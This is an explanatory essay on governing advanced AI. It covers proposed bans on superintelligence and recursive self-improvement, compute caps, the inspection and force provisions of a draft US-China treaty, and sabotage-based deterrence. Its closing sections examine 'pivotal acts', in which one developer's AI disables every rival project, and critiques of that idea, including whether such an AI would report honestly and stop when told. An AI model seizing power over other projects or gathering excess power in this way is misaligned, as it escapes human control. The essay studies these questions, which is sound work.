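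A domestic ban could still make a treaty easier to reach. American negotiators would be more convincing if their own companies had already stopped, and the new department would have experience of inspecting AI developers. But Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and in the week it was introduced President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligence. That bill could not bind American or Chinese companies working in their own countries.

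### Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar suggested a narrower law. A day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican support.

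It is not clear what the skinny bill would forbid. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason found that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

Casar could copy the Act's approach and ban any AI capable of automating AI research, but such a ban on a capability would have the same problem with existing models. Or he could ban projects that aim to have AI build its own successor, which would keep far more of today's AI legal. A bank could then use a model to write software, but an AI company could not use the same model to design the next one.

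He would still have to decide how much help from AI is too much. If any help counts, nearly every AI company would be breaking the law, because their engineers use AI to write code. If only fully autonomous research counts, as under MAIM, Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 would have been legal. A rule in between might require people to approve each important decision. Inspectors would then have to check whether those people were reviewing the work or just clicking "approve".

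### One model under every rule

A model that can do most of an AI researcher's work might before long take only 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is half the lowest cap that any of these proposals sets. If training such a model with the methods of 2026 would take 10^26 FLOP, developers would need methods 200 times as efficient. Getting there would take about five years if efficiency triples each year, and about three if it grows sixfold a year.

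| Rule | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Legal under the cap, but subject to safeguards; the ban on human-level AI might apply |
| MIRI draft | Below the training ban, but inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Aguirre's proposal | Legal under the cap; probably needs approval as an autonomous, general and intelligent system |
| Conditional treaty | Audited only if the compute threshold is below 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
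| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Not covered |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, precursor traits | Banned |
| Ban on projects that aim at recursive self-improvement | Legal until somebody uses it to build its successor |
| MAIM | Tolerated until it does AI research fully autonomously |

None of the compute caps would ban this model. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft would at least bring it to an official's attention, because each has a much lower threshold for oversight. A threshold that is too high would weaken the conditional treaty most, because its safety institutes might be able to recognise the danger but nobody would have asked them to examine the model.

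Under Miotti's treaty, the developer might argue that the model was a specialist in AI research and so did not count as human-level AI. That argument would be weak if the model could read papers, write programs, plan experiments and explain the results. But a court or agency would have to settle the question, and the developer could use the model in the meantime.

The Act's list of precursor traits gives the clearest answer. It also covers internal use, which matters because a developer might keep such a model for its own research. But someone first has to discover what the model can do, and by then its weights exist and could be stolen. If the developer doesn't run the right tests, or doesn't report the results, the government might never find out.

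### False alarms and misses

The opposite case is a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on weather records alone, which can only forecast storms. Miotti's cap would ban it, and the Act's pause would stop it too if regulators counted it as an advanced AI system. A ban on capabilities or on dangerous projects would allow it. The MIRI draft could exempt it, but only on the basis of its purpose.

A compute cap allows some dangerous training runs and forbids some harmless ones because it doesn't measure danger directly. Its great advantage is that a developer can tell before training whether a run would be legal. As algorithms improve, more dangerous runs fall under the cap, and lowering it to prevent them forbids more harmless work.

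Testing for dangerous abilities would exempt the weather model, but a test shows only what the testers manage to get a model to do, and the model may be able to do much more if someone later gives it better tools. To deal with this, the sponsors first defined superintelligence to include AI that people could "easily" modify. That definition would have missed fewer dangerous models, but a cautious regulator could always think of another modification to check, and a developer could hardly check them all.

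A rule based on developers' aims would interfere least with ordinary users. It would work well against a company that advertised its plans, as Anthropic did when its share filing described "closing the loop". Other companies would quickly leave such phrases out. The rule would also miss a developer who set out to build a better programming assistant and ended up with a system that could run a research laboratory. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by inferring intent from a breach of its training limits, but that brings back the weaknesses of a compute cap.

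A rule can allow more false alarms when the consequences for the people it catches are mild. If developers who cross a threshold only have to fill in a form and let an inspector run some tests, the threshold can be very low, because the owners of a few thousand harmless models will lose only a little time. The rule has to be much more precise if they face 20 years in prison. The Act attaches its heaviest penalties to some of its vaguest terms. A safer design would use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and keep criminal penalties for developers who hid a model from the testers or continued after being ordered to stop.

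## Who enforces a treaty, and does it need the threat of force?

The MIRI draft gives most of the enforcement to the United States and China, the two countries most able to break the rules. Scher and colleagues think that no AI treaty could work without both countries, and that each would insist on doing its own checks on the other.

### The council, the technical body and the inspectors

An Executive Council governs the treaty. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it can act only when both agree. They can add other states later, or invite them to discussions without giving them a vote.

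A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how data centres use them and decides which research to restrict. Either superpower can veto its decisions. In an emergency, such as the discovery of a much more efficient training method, its director-general can immediately change the limits on training, chips or research. But the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either superpower could let a tighter limit expire.

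Inspectors from both countries must approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. During a run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It must pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered, and their intelligence agencies make their own checks. American companies would therefore have to show Chinese inspectors their code and data, though the inspectors could not take any data away.

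Each member also needs a national agency to tell researchers what the research ban covers and penalise those who break it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people build the most advanced models. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a new approach to AI might come from outside those companies. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

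*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is similar but spreads power more widely. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Question | MIRI draft | Book website's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
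| Who must approve a surprise inspection? | Every council member | A majority of the council |
| What if nobody answers a request to train a model? | The run cannot start | The developer may start after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time |
| Who sees the details of approved runs? | The technical body and both superpowers | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation |

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly. But amendments take effect for all members as soon as the council agrees, so countries such as India or France would have to accept limits that only the United States and China had voted for, or leave the treaty.

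Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### What could inspectors find?

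Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. But a hundred H100s need only 70 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary building.

The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The last column assumes that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

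| H100s in the cluster | How hard to find | When authorities should have found them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Difficult | Year 2 | 2 years |

These dates conflict with the treaty's deadline. Members have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site, yet Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest of these clusters to take up to two years. Honest governments would probably miss the deadline, and at first would be hard to tell apart from governments hiding clusters.

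A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the main training limit in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times the limit. Missing a cluster of this size might therefore be tolerable with today's algorithms. It would be much more dangerous with better ones, which is why inspections depend on the research ban.

Smuggling makes the search harder because official sales records may not show who has the smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 1,000 chips each.

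To find small clusters, the authorities would have to rely mostly on people. They could interview the technicians who install servers, pose as buyers on the black market, or pay owners to hand over their chips. The draft also protects whistleblowers by forbidding retaliation, cancelling any secrecy agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, and offering asylum to them and their families. These protections would help most in countries that people can leave freely. A government running a secret project could choose loyal staff and stop their families from leaving the country.

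At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and need to find out what the chips are being used for. They can install cameras and measure the site's power use and network traffic. They can also ask the operator for a log of the work and rerun some of that work to check that the results match. Research on algorithms is much harder to observe. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

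Inspection would be easier if chips had secure built-in controls that reported their location and limited their use. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in a 2024 report, which Scher and colleagues cite, that it would take two to five years to develop controls that a capable government could not secretly defeat, and perhaps only months to develop weaker ones. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they thought development would still take the full two to five years. They hope that adding the controls to existing chips would then take another year or two. If serious work had started in November 2025, a secure system would be ready between late 2028 and late 2032. Until then, inspectors would have to visit data centres in person.

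### From suspicion to inspection

Suppose American satellites show that an aluminium smelter in China is using its normal amount of power, but no metal is leaving the site. The United States can raise this with China and the council. China then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approves, China must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member state may watch the smelter and search people and vehicles as they leave. This power matters because 100 H100s fill only about 13 servers, which would fit in a truck. Both countries have to accept the members of the inspection team, and no country has to host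 more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The explanation and the wait for access could take six days, even if the council decided instantly. In that time, a hidden cluster of about 2,000 H100s could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days would take about 195,000 H100s, which would be very hard to hide. The United States could also save time by asking for an inspection immediately.

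The weak point of the MIRI draft is that both superpowers on the council have to approve a challenge inspection, so China could block an inspection of its own smelter and the United States could block one of a warehouse in Nevada. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Neither rule can force a superpower to let inspectors in, but a state that kept them out under the convention's rule would clearly be breaking the treaty, whereas under the MIRI draft it would be using its veto.

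This veto matters less at declared sites, where members accept continuous inspection without a vote. It also doesn't stop American intelligence agencies from watching the smelter, and they would probably treat a refusal as a bad sign.

If inspectors found a hidden data centre, the council could demand closer monitoring, order China to give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But it would first have to agree that China had broken the treaty, and China would have a vote on that too. Smaller countries have no such protection, so the council could rule on a violation by Brazil or Japan, but it would mostly have to negotiate over one by either of its two founding members.

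### Protective Actions

The draft calls its forceful measures Protective Actions. They include hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. Any member may take them alone, without the council's permission, if it has credible evidence that someone is building ASI or is about to.

The draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build ASI, so a run of just over 10^24 FLOP might provide legal grounds for an attack, even if the evidence showed nothing close to superintelligence. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, a state must also try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

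A state that attacks must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members, including the one under attack, promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. The council reviews every attack afterwards, but it can criticise one only by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against an American strike.

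Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such force, including Stuxnet, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with UN weapons inspectors. These cases show that strong states will attack weaker ones over a forbidden weapons programme. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of whether the United States would bomb a data centre in China.

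The promise not to retaliate is potentially the most valuable part of these rules, because the fear of a wider war makes such attacks so dangerous. It would also be the hardest promise for a government to keep. A president whose country had just lost a hundred-billion-dollar data centre would be under great pressure to retaliate, whatever an earlier president had signed.

### Countries outside the treaty and countries that leave

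Countries that never joined the treaty could also face Protective Actions. The draft justifies this with the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argues that ASI would arrive so fast that states may have to act first. But Article 51 applies when "an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. These countries also would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. If Russia stayed out, members would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power over a rule it had never accepted.

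Under the MIRI draft, members may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. Before leaving, a state must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. The ban still applies after it leaves, and other countries may attack it if it tries to build ASI. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a similar withdrawal clause, but a state that left it could test whatever it liked.

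A state that wanted to race would have little reason to give up its chips first. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Alternatively, members could put their most important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

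The switches would stop a project much less violently than missiles. But each superpower would gain the power to shut down AI services that the other's economy relied on, and might be tempted to use it in an unrelated dispute. The host country would also have to be unable to remove the switches, which depends on secure hardware that nobody has finished developing.

### How much does the treaty rely on deterrence?

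Yudkowsky made the best-known case for enforcing an AI treaty by force. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that a pause was not enough, and called for a worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large AI cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He was asking governments to enforce an agreement among states, not encouraging private violence. The MIRI draft also allows airstrikes, but only as a last resort, and it leaves open how much risk of nuclear war its members should accept.

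In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a voluntary moratorium without verification would be "toothless", and that states would break their promises without the threat of force. The MIRI draft, which came out eight months later, includes both inspections and Protective Actions, which address much of this criticism.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should come first. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the tools of MAIM as "scaffolding" for agreements that states could legitimately enforce. They argue that wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that governments won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason. So they would start with spying and sabotage, before any treaty exists, and gradually replace them with inspections.

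Scher and colleagues also rely on deterrence. They call it "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and want members to gather their chips in declared sites partly because those sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. This deterrence by denial resembles MAIM's rule that data centres must stay within a rival's reach. A treaty and deterrence therefore overlap, and a government that chose the MIRI draft would still need plans for sabotaging its rivals.

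The treaty would change when governments used those plans. They would have to judge whether someone had exceeded an agreed limit, rather than whether a rival's research had become fully autonomous, as under MAIM. The limit is well below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect danger, so governments should have more time to respond to a breach than to fully autonomous research.

Shared evidence should also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example with invented figures, a state's spies flagged 45 real recursions and 95 harmless projects, so about one alarm in three was correct. Suppose inspectors visited all 140 sites and cleared nine in ten of the harmless projects and none of the real recursions. About ten harmless projects would remain under suspicion, and more than four alarms in five would be correct. But if all the sites were in one country, inspecting them would take seven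 years at that country's limit of 20 inspections a year. The council would have to raise the limit, or inspectors would have to choose their targets very well.

The treaty's procedure also gives a suspected state several chances to explain itself before anyone attacks. MAIM's escalation ladder serves a similar purpose, but its early steps include sabotage, while the treaty's first step is a letter. Scher and colleagues admit that no treaty can make a frightened government wait for the procedure to finish.

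Sabotage might also make a treaty harder to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while their missiles were aimed at each other, so a threat does not rule out an agreement. Actual attacks could do more harm to negotiations. For example, a Chinese company that had lost months of work to American hackers would be reluctant to let American inspectors examine its computers. Threats of sabotage would therefore best support a treaty if states rarely had to carry them out.

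Whether a treaty needs force depends on who might break it. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, so trade restrictions could stop them. Between the United States and China, the main penalty might be that the other side would start racing again, as it was under the nuclear test limit. That would deter a government that expected a race to end in disaster for everyone, but not one that expected to win, and sanctions might be too slow. A treaty therefore seems to need some credible way to disable a project, although with good inspections and low limits, governments should need it much less often than under MAIM.

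### How far have the United States and China come?

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path from today's diplomacy to a full treaty. The two governments would begin with joint declarations about the responsible use of AI. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after these steps.

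The 2026 talks have addressed a little of this. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out American export controls on AI chips, and easing them is probably among the concessions China most wants.

Six days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments announced an agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. President Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

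Outside analysts expected little more in the near future. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quoted Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute. She said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they placed on AI for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings between them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

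Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. On 20 November, after returning from the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It is unclear which decisions this covers. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying "any military decisions", whereas Udinmwen described the understanding as covering major ones. The difference is large, because armed forces could use AI for everything from ordering spare parts to choosing targets.

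None of these agreements limits AI development. The United States and China may still train models of any size, build as many data centres as they like and fully automate their AI research. The military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel only helps the two governments talk when something goes wrong.

The channel could still be useful under either a treaty or MAIM. A government that saw something strange at a rival's data centre could ask about it before deciding whether to sabotage the site. But the answer would be much more useful if the government could check it. If the two countries exchanged lists of their large data centres, as Scher and colleagues suggest, each could at least compare the other's list with its own satellite pictures.

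## What would a pivotal act forbid, and who would carry it out?

In a pivotal act, narrowly defined, one actor uses a powerful AI to destroy or disable whatever everyone else would need to build another, without asking them first. This makes other people's decisions irrelevant, whereas a treaty and MAIM are both meant to influence those decisions.

### What counts as pivotal?

Yudkowsky himself defines a pivotal act much more widely, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. The definition appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website he used to explain ideas about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The word "pivotal" once covered disasters too, such as an AI wiping out humanity. By late 2021 researchers were using it only for good outcomes, because they kept needing a word for those alone.

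The billion-year test is meant to stop people from stretching the term. Yudkowsky worried that researchers would choose comfortable projects and then find a faint connection to human survival. For example, someone could write about robotic trucks putting drivers out of work and argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race.

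The Arbital entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing but not pivotal, because the game would go on much as before. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, don't count either, because they wouldn't solve the alignment problem.

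Some pivotal acts would forbid nothing. For example, an AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In six months, each copy would have 5,000 years to work on alignment. Other developers could continue, but they would no longer be in a close race with the people trying to make AI safe.

Only one item on Arbital's list, preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, is a prohibition. Arguments about AI policy are mostly about this kind of act. The list includes a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, so a very strong treaty might almost qualify under the wide definition, but it would not qualify under the narrow one because many states would have agreed to it.

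### What would burning all the GPUs involve?

The AI in *AGI Ruin* burns all GPUs using nanomachines, microscopic robots that spread across the world to find the chips. Yudkowsky expected any realistic pivotal act to shock people, so he picked one he could truthfully say he did not advocate. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power someone would need to stop others from destroying the world in the next six months to three years. MIRI's current edition of the essay replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use", but the argument is the same.

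After melting today's chips, the nanomachines would have to stay and stop anyone from connecting new GPUs together, because people would make more. Yudkowsky has said that even a nuclear strike on every chip factory would not be pivotal, since countries would rebuild the factories within a generation.

The six parts of a prohibition look strange when applied to this example:

| Part | Burning all GPUs |
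|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Nobody announces one, but training a large AI model becomes impossible |
| Whom it binds | Everyone in the world except, perhaps, the actor |
| Observable sign | Whatever features the nanomachines use to recognise a GPU |
| Enforcer | An AI developer, or the AI itself |
| Sanction | Loss of the chips, whatever the owner was using them for |
| Condition for lifting | Whenever whoever controls the AI decides |

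People can choose to break an ordinary law, though they may then have to answer for it in court. A pivotal act would remove that choice, and no court could hear an appeal. If the act destroyed GPUs, a hospital that used them to analyse scans would lose them just as an AI company would, and a company would lose them even if it would happily have obeyed a ban.

But the developer would still need to define what to destroy. Ordinary processors can also train AI models, though usually less efficiently. Engineers could study which chips the nanomachines destroyed and design a new AI chip that didn't match the pattern. The developer could respond by destroying every powerful computer, but that would do far more damage to the economy. A cap on FLOP has a similar weakness, since both rules rely on a rough proxy for danger, though treaty negotiators could revise a cap openly after hearing from the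 people it affected.

### Why might no safe act be strong enough?

Yudkowsky argues that no pivotal act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to do so too. Yudkowsky expects five more within two years.
2. At least one of them will build such an AI unsafely unless somebody stops them all.
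3. An AI that is safe only because it is weak will not stop them.
4. People can't stop them unaided. The other developers don't want to stop, and they are about as capable as anyone who might try to make them.
5. The AI must therefore be able to do things that its makers could not have worked out for themselves.
6. An AI that capable is safe only if its makers have designed it correctly, much as a nuclear reactor is safe only while its controls work.

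Any AI able to stop the other projects could therefore also kill everyone if its makers had made a mistake. They could not find the mistake by trial and error. Developers normally let an AI fail many times in a harmless setting until it learns, but they could not repeatedly try to burn the world's GPUs, because other people would notice the first failed attempt. The AI's good behaviour would have to carry over from its training to a situation it had never faced.

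The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. People may be unable to stop AI projects today because they lack political support, and a cleverer AI is only one way to make up for that. A commenter on Critch's 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no allies, and someone with unlimited political power would need no advanced AI, but any realistic plan would need some of both. A coalition of governments might get by with a fairly weak AI that helped it inspect data centres, whereas a company acting alone would need a much more powerful one.

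Yudkowsky ridicules a milder suggestion to have GPT-4 post well-informed arguments on Twitter. He is surely right that this would not stop a determined competitor, but it is only one weak plan. He offers no proof that all weak plans would fail, though he sees no reason to expect a good one to exist.

The last step depends on whether great ability in one area brings dangerous abilities in others. Yudkowsky argues that it usually does, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. This is less obvious for specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and can't do much else. But stopping every AI project on Earth would take engineering, hacking and some understanding of how people would respond, so a specialised program would probably not be enough.

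One critic suggested that an AI might need only a month to find a few flaws in common software and write a successor to Stuxnet. The original Stuxnet probably left most of its targets working, which is a discouraging precedent. A worm meant to end AI development would have to reach nearly all the important projects and keep working after their owners restored their backups. Those owners would have capable AI too. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore quite persuasive for a developer acting alone.

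### What would people have to trust the AI to do?

The AI would have to understand which chips its makers meant and destroy them without hurting people or wrecking similar-looking machines. It would have to report honestly on its progress and stop when told to. It would also have to avoid making itself more powerful than the job required, although extra power would help with almost any job. Its makers might not get a chance to correct a failure.

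Yudkowsky would accept very bad odds. He writes that he would take an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense only if the alternative is even worse. Let *q* be the chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe and *r* the chance that one happens if nobody makes the attempt. If success would remove the danger completely, trying reduces the overall risk only when:

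*q* < *r*

Yudkowsky thinks *r* is close to 1, so even a *q* of 0.5 would be an improvement. Someone who put *r* at 0.1 would want much better odds before letting a company try. The value of *r* also depends on what else people might do. If governments had a good chance of agreeing on a treaty, *r* would be lower, and the case for a pivotal act would be weaker.

Yudkowsky would reduce *q* by giving the AI a narrow task. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* distinguishes an AI that carries out limited orders from a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. The first kind can stop and ask its users what they meant. Its makers can try to give it only as much power as the order requires, and they don't have to explain everything that people value. Describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than describing a good future for humanity.

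According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the next ones from destroying the world. This means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the one that looks least alarming. A plan to break a lot of machinery might be better than a peaceful one that required the AI to predict and manipulate millions of people. By this standard, burning all GPUs is a poor choice because the nanomachines would have to work almost everywhere on Earth, which Yudkowsky considers needlessly hard to make safe.

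Limiting the AI is also difficult because, as Yudkowsky warns in *Limited AGI*, an AI can often work out a forbidden skill from more general ones. An AI that had never studied hacking might still learn to do it from a good knowledge of computers.

Even its supporters claim only a modest gain from the task-based approach. The Arbital entry says it might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that taking orders from people would add much safety. He thought an advanced AI could predict most of its users' orders and that its mistakes would usually be harmless, since it would be unlikely to guess, for example, that they wanted it to kill them. An AI that had to consult a person before every important decision would also be at a great disadvantage against competitors.

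Yudkowsky replied that getting an AI to make a burrito without side effects might be far easier than getting it to predict whether people would approve of AI-made burritos in the long run. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build. Nobody has built either kind of AI, so the disagreement remains open. After a successful pivotal act, the AI would no longer have competitors, so Christiano's worry about them would matter less.

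However, a lasting ban is hard to frame as a limited task, because stopping the whole world from building AI has no clear end, unlike painting a car pink. A developer could give the AI a series of short orders, each to destroy whatever people had built since the last one. Each order would be limited, but a few people would control an extremely powerful AI for years. The Arbital entry calls this a moral hazard, because they might be tempted to use the AI for other things.

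### Does planning a pivotal act make the world more dangerous?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote his essay in April 2022 after meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force. The laboratory might hack its competitors and erase their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or flood the media with campaigns to have them closed legally. It could also demonstrate one of these abilities and threaten to use it.

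Critch argues that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it. The laboratory would have to hire people comfortable with a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew, colleagues would start to distrust anyone who sounded too much like an outsider, and some would leave.

People who left the laboratory might reveal its plan. Other AI companies would then learn that it was prepared to attack them, and would fear for their property and perhaps their lives. They would have more reason to race and take risks. The laboratory might also rush, since waiting could give a competitor time to stop it or prepare a defence.

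In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a June 2022 follow-up, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive would have reason to worry. Employees willing to break into other people's property for the greater good might decide that their employer is an obstacle to it. One of them could copy the AI onto a memory stick and use it against the company.

Another reason to distrust a norm that favours pivotal acts is that the most overconfident company would in effect decide for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have an AI that is too dangerous to use, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

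Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act contains a plain mistake. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he argues it doesn't follow that the first company to build a safe AGI should be the one to stop the rest. Before it got that far, the company would probably develop other surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

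Critch would like humanity to have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

Several readers replied that Critch had underestimated how hard it is to get governments to act. One wrote that people who consider a pivotal act generally do so because they have given up on persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". Another pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Its risks are much easier to understand than those of AI, and there is far less money in it. About a year later, the same reader admitted that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI than he had expected.

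By late 2026, alarm about AI had helped to put a ban before the US Congress, and Washington and Beijing were holding talks but had not agreed to any limit on AI development. This supports Critch's view that demonstrations can get outsiders' attention, but it does not yet show that attention leads to effective rules.

Other critics said that companies were already racing for money and prestige, so a few people's plans for a pivotal act would make little difference. They may be right about companies, but under MAIM a project that openly planned to disable all its rivals would be an obvious target for sabotage by governments.

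A more basic objection to Critch is that he lists the downsides of a pivotal act but does not compare its chance of success with that of joint action. A pivotal act might still be the best plan available despite those downsides. One commenter questioned whether anyone would need to shut down the other projects at all, since a safe AI might protect people directly, by developing vaccines, for example, or deter other AIs by threatening to respond to an attack. But the commenter later noted that a careful project might fall behind a reckless one.

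### Could many actors do it together?

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal outcome", a large change that many institutions bring about together and that makes the world safer. His example is an "AI immune system". Computer networks everywhere would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and different countries might install them in their own territory. He thinks this would be safer than a single act because it could happen gradually, without anyone having to fear a sudden attack on the whole world.

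In a comment on Critch's follow-up, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such things are scary.

Other readers raised practical problems. One thought the pulse devices would effectively be missiles, so a false alarm could mean firing a missile into China or Russia. Another pointed out that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, and that a sufficiently clever AI could probably hack it.

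These questions can be answered. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty sets out who would inspect the chips, how a suspected state could defend itself, and when members could use force. It is roughly Critch's pivotal outcome with the details specified, including alarming ones such as airstrikes.

By then Yudkowsky was also arguing for a treaty. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for an international halt. This was partly consistent with *AGI Ruin*, which had already allowed that restraint by every powerful actor could do more than postpone the danger if hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In 2022, though, Yudkowsky clearly thought such a halt was unachievable. MIRI's draft tries to achieve it through controls on chip factories and a research ban.

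### What happens the day after?

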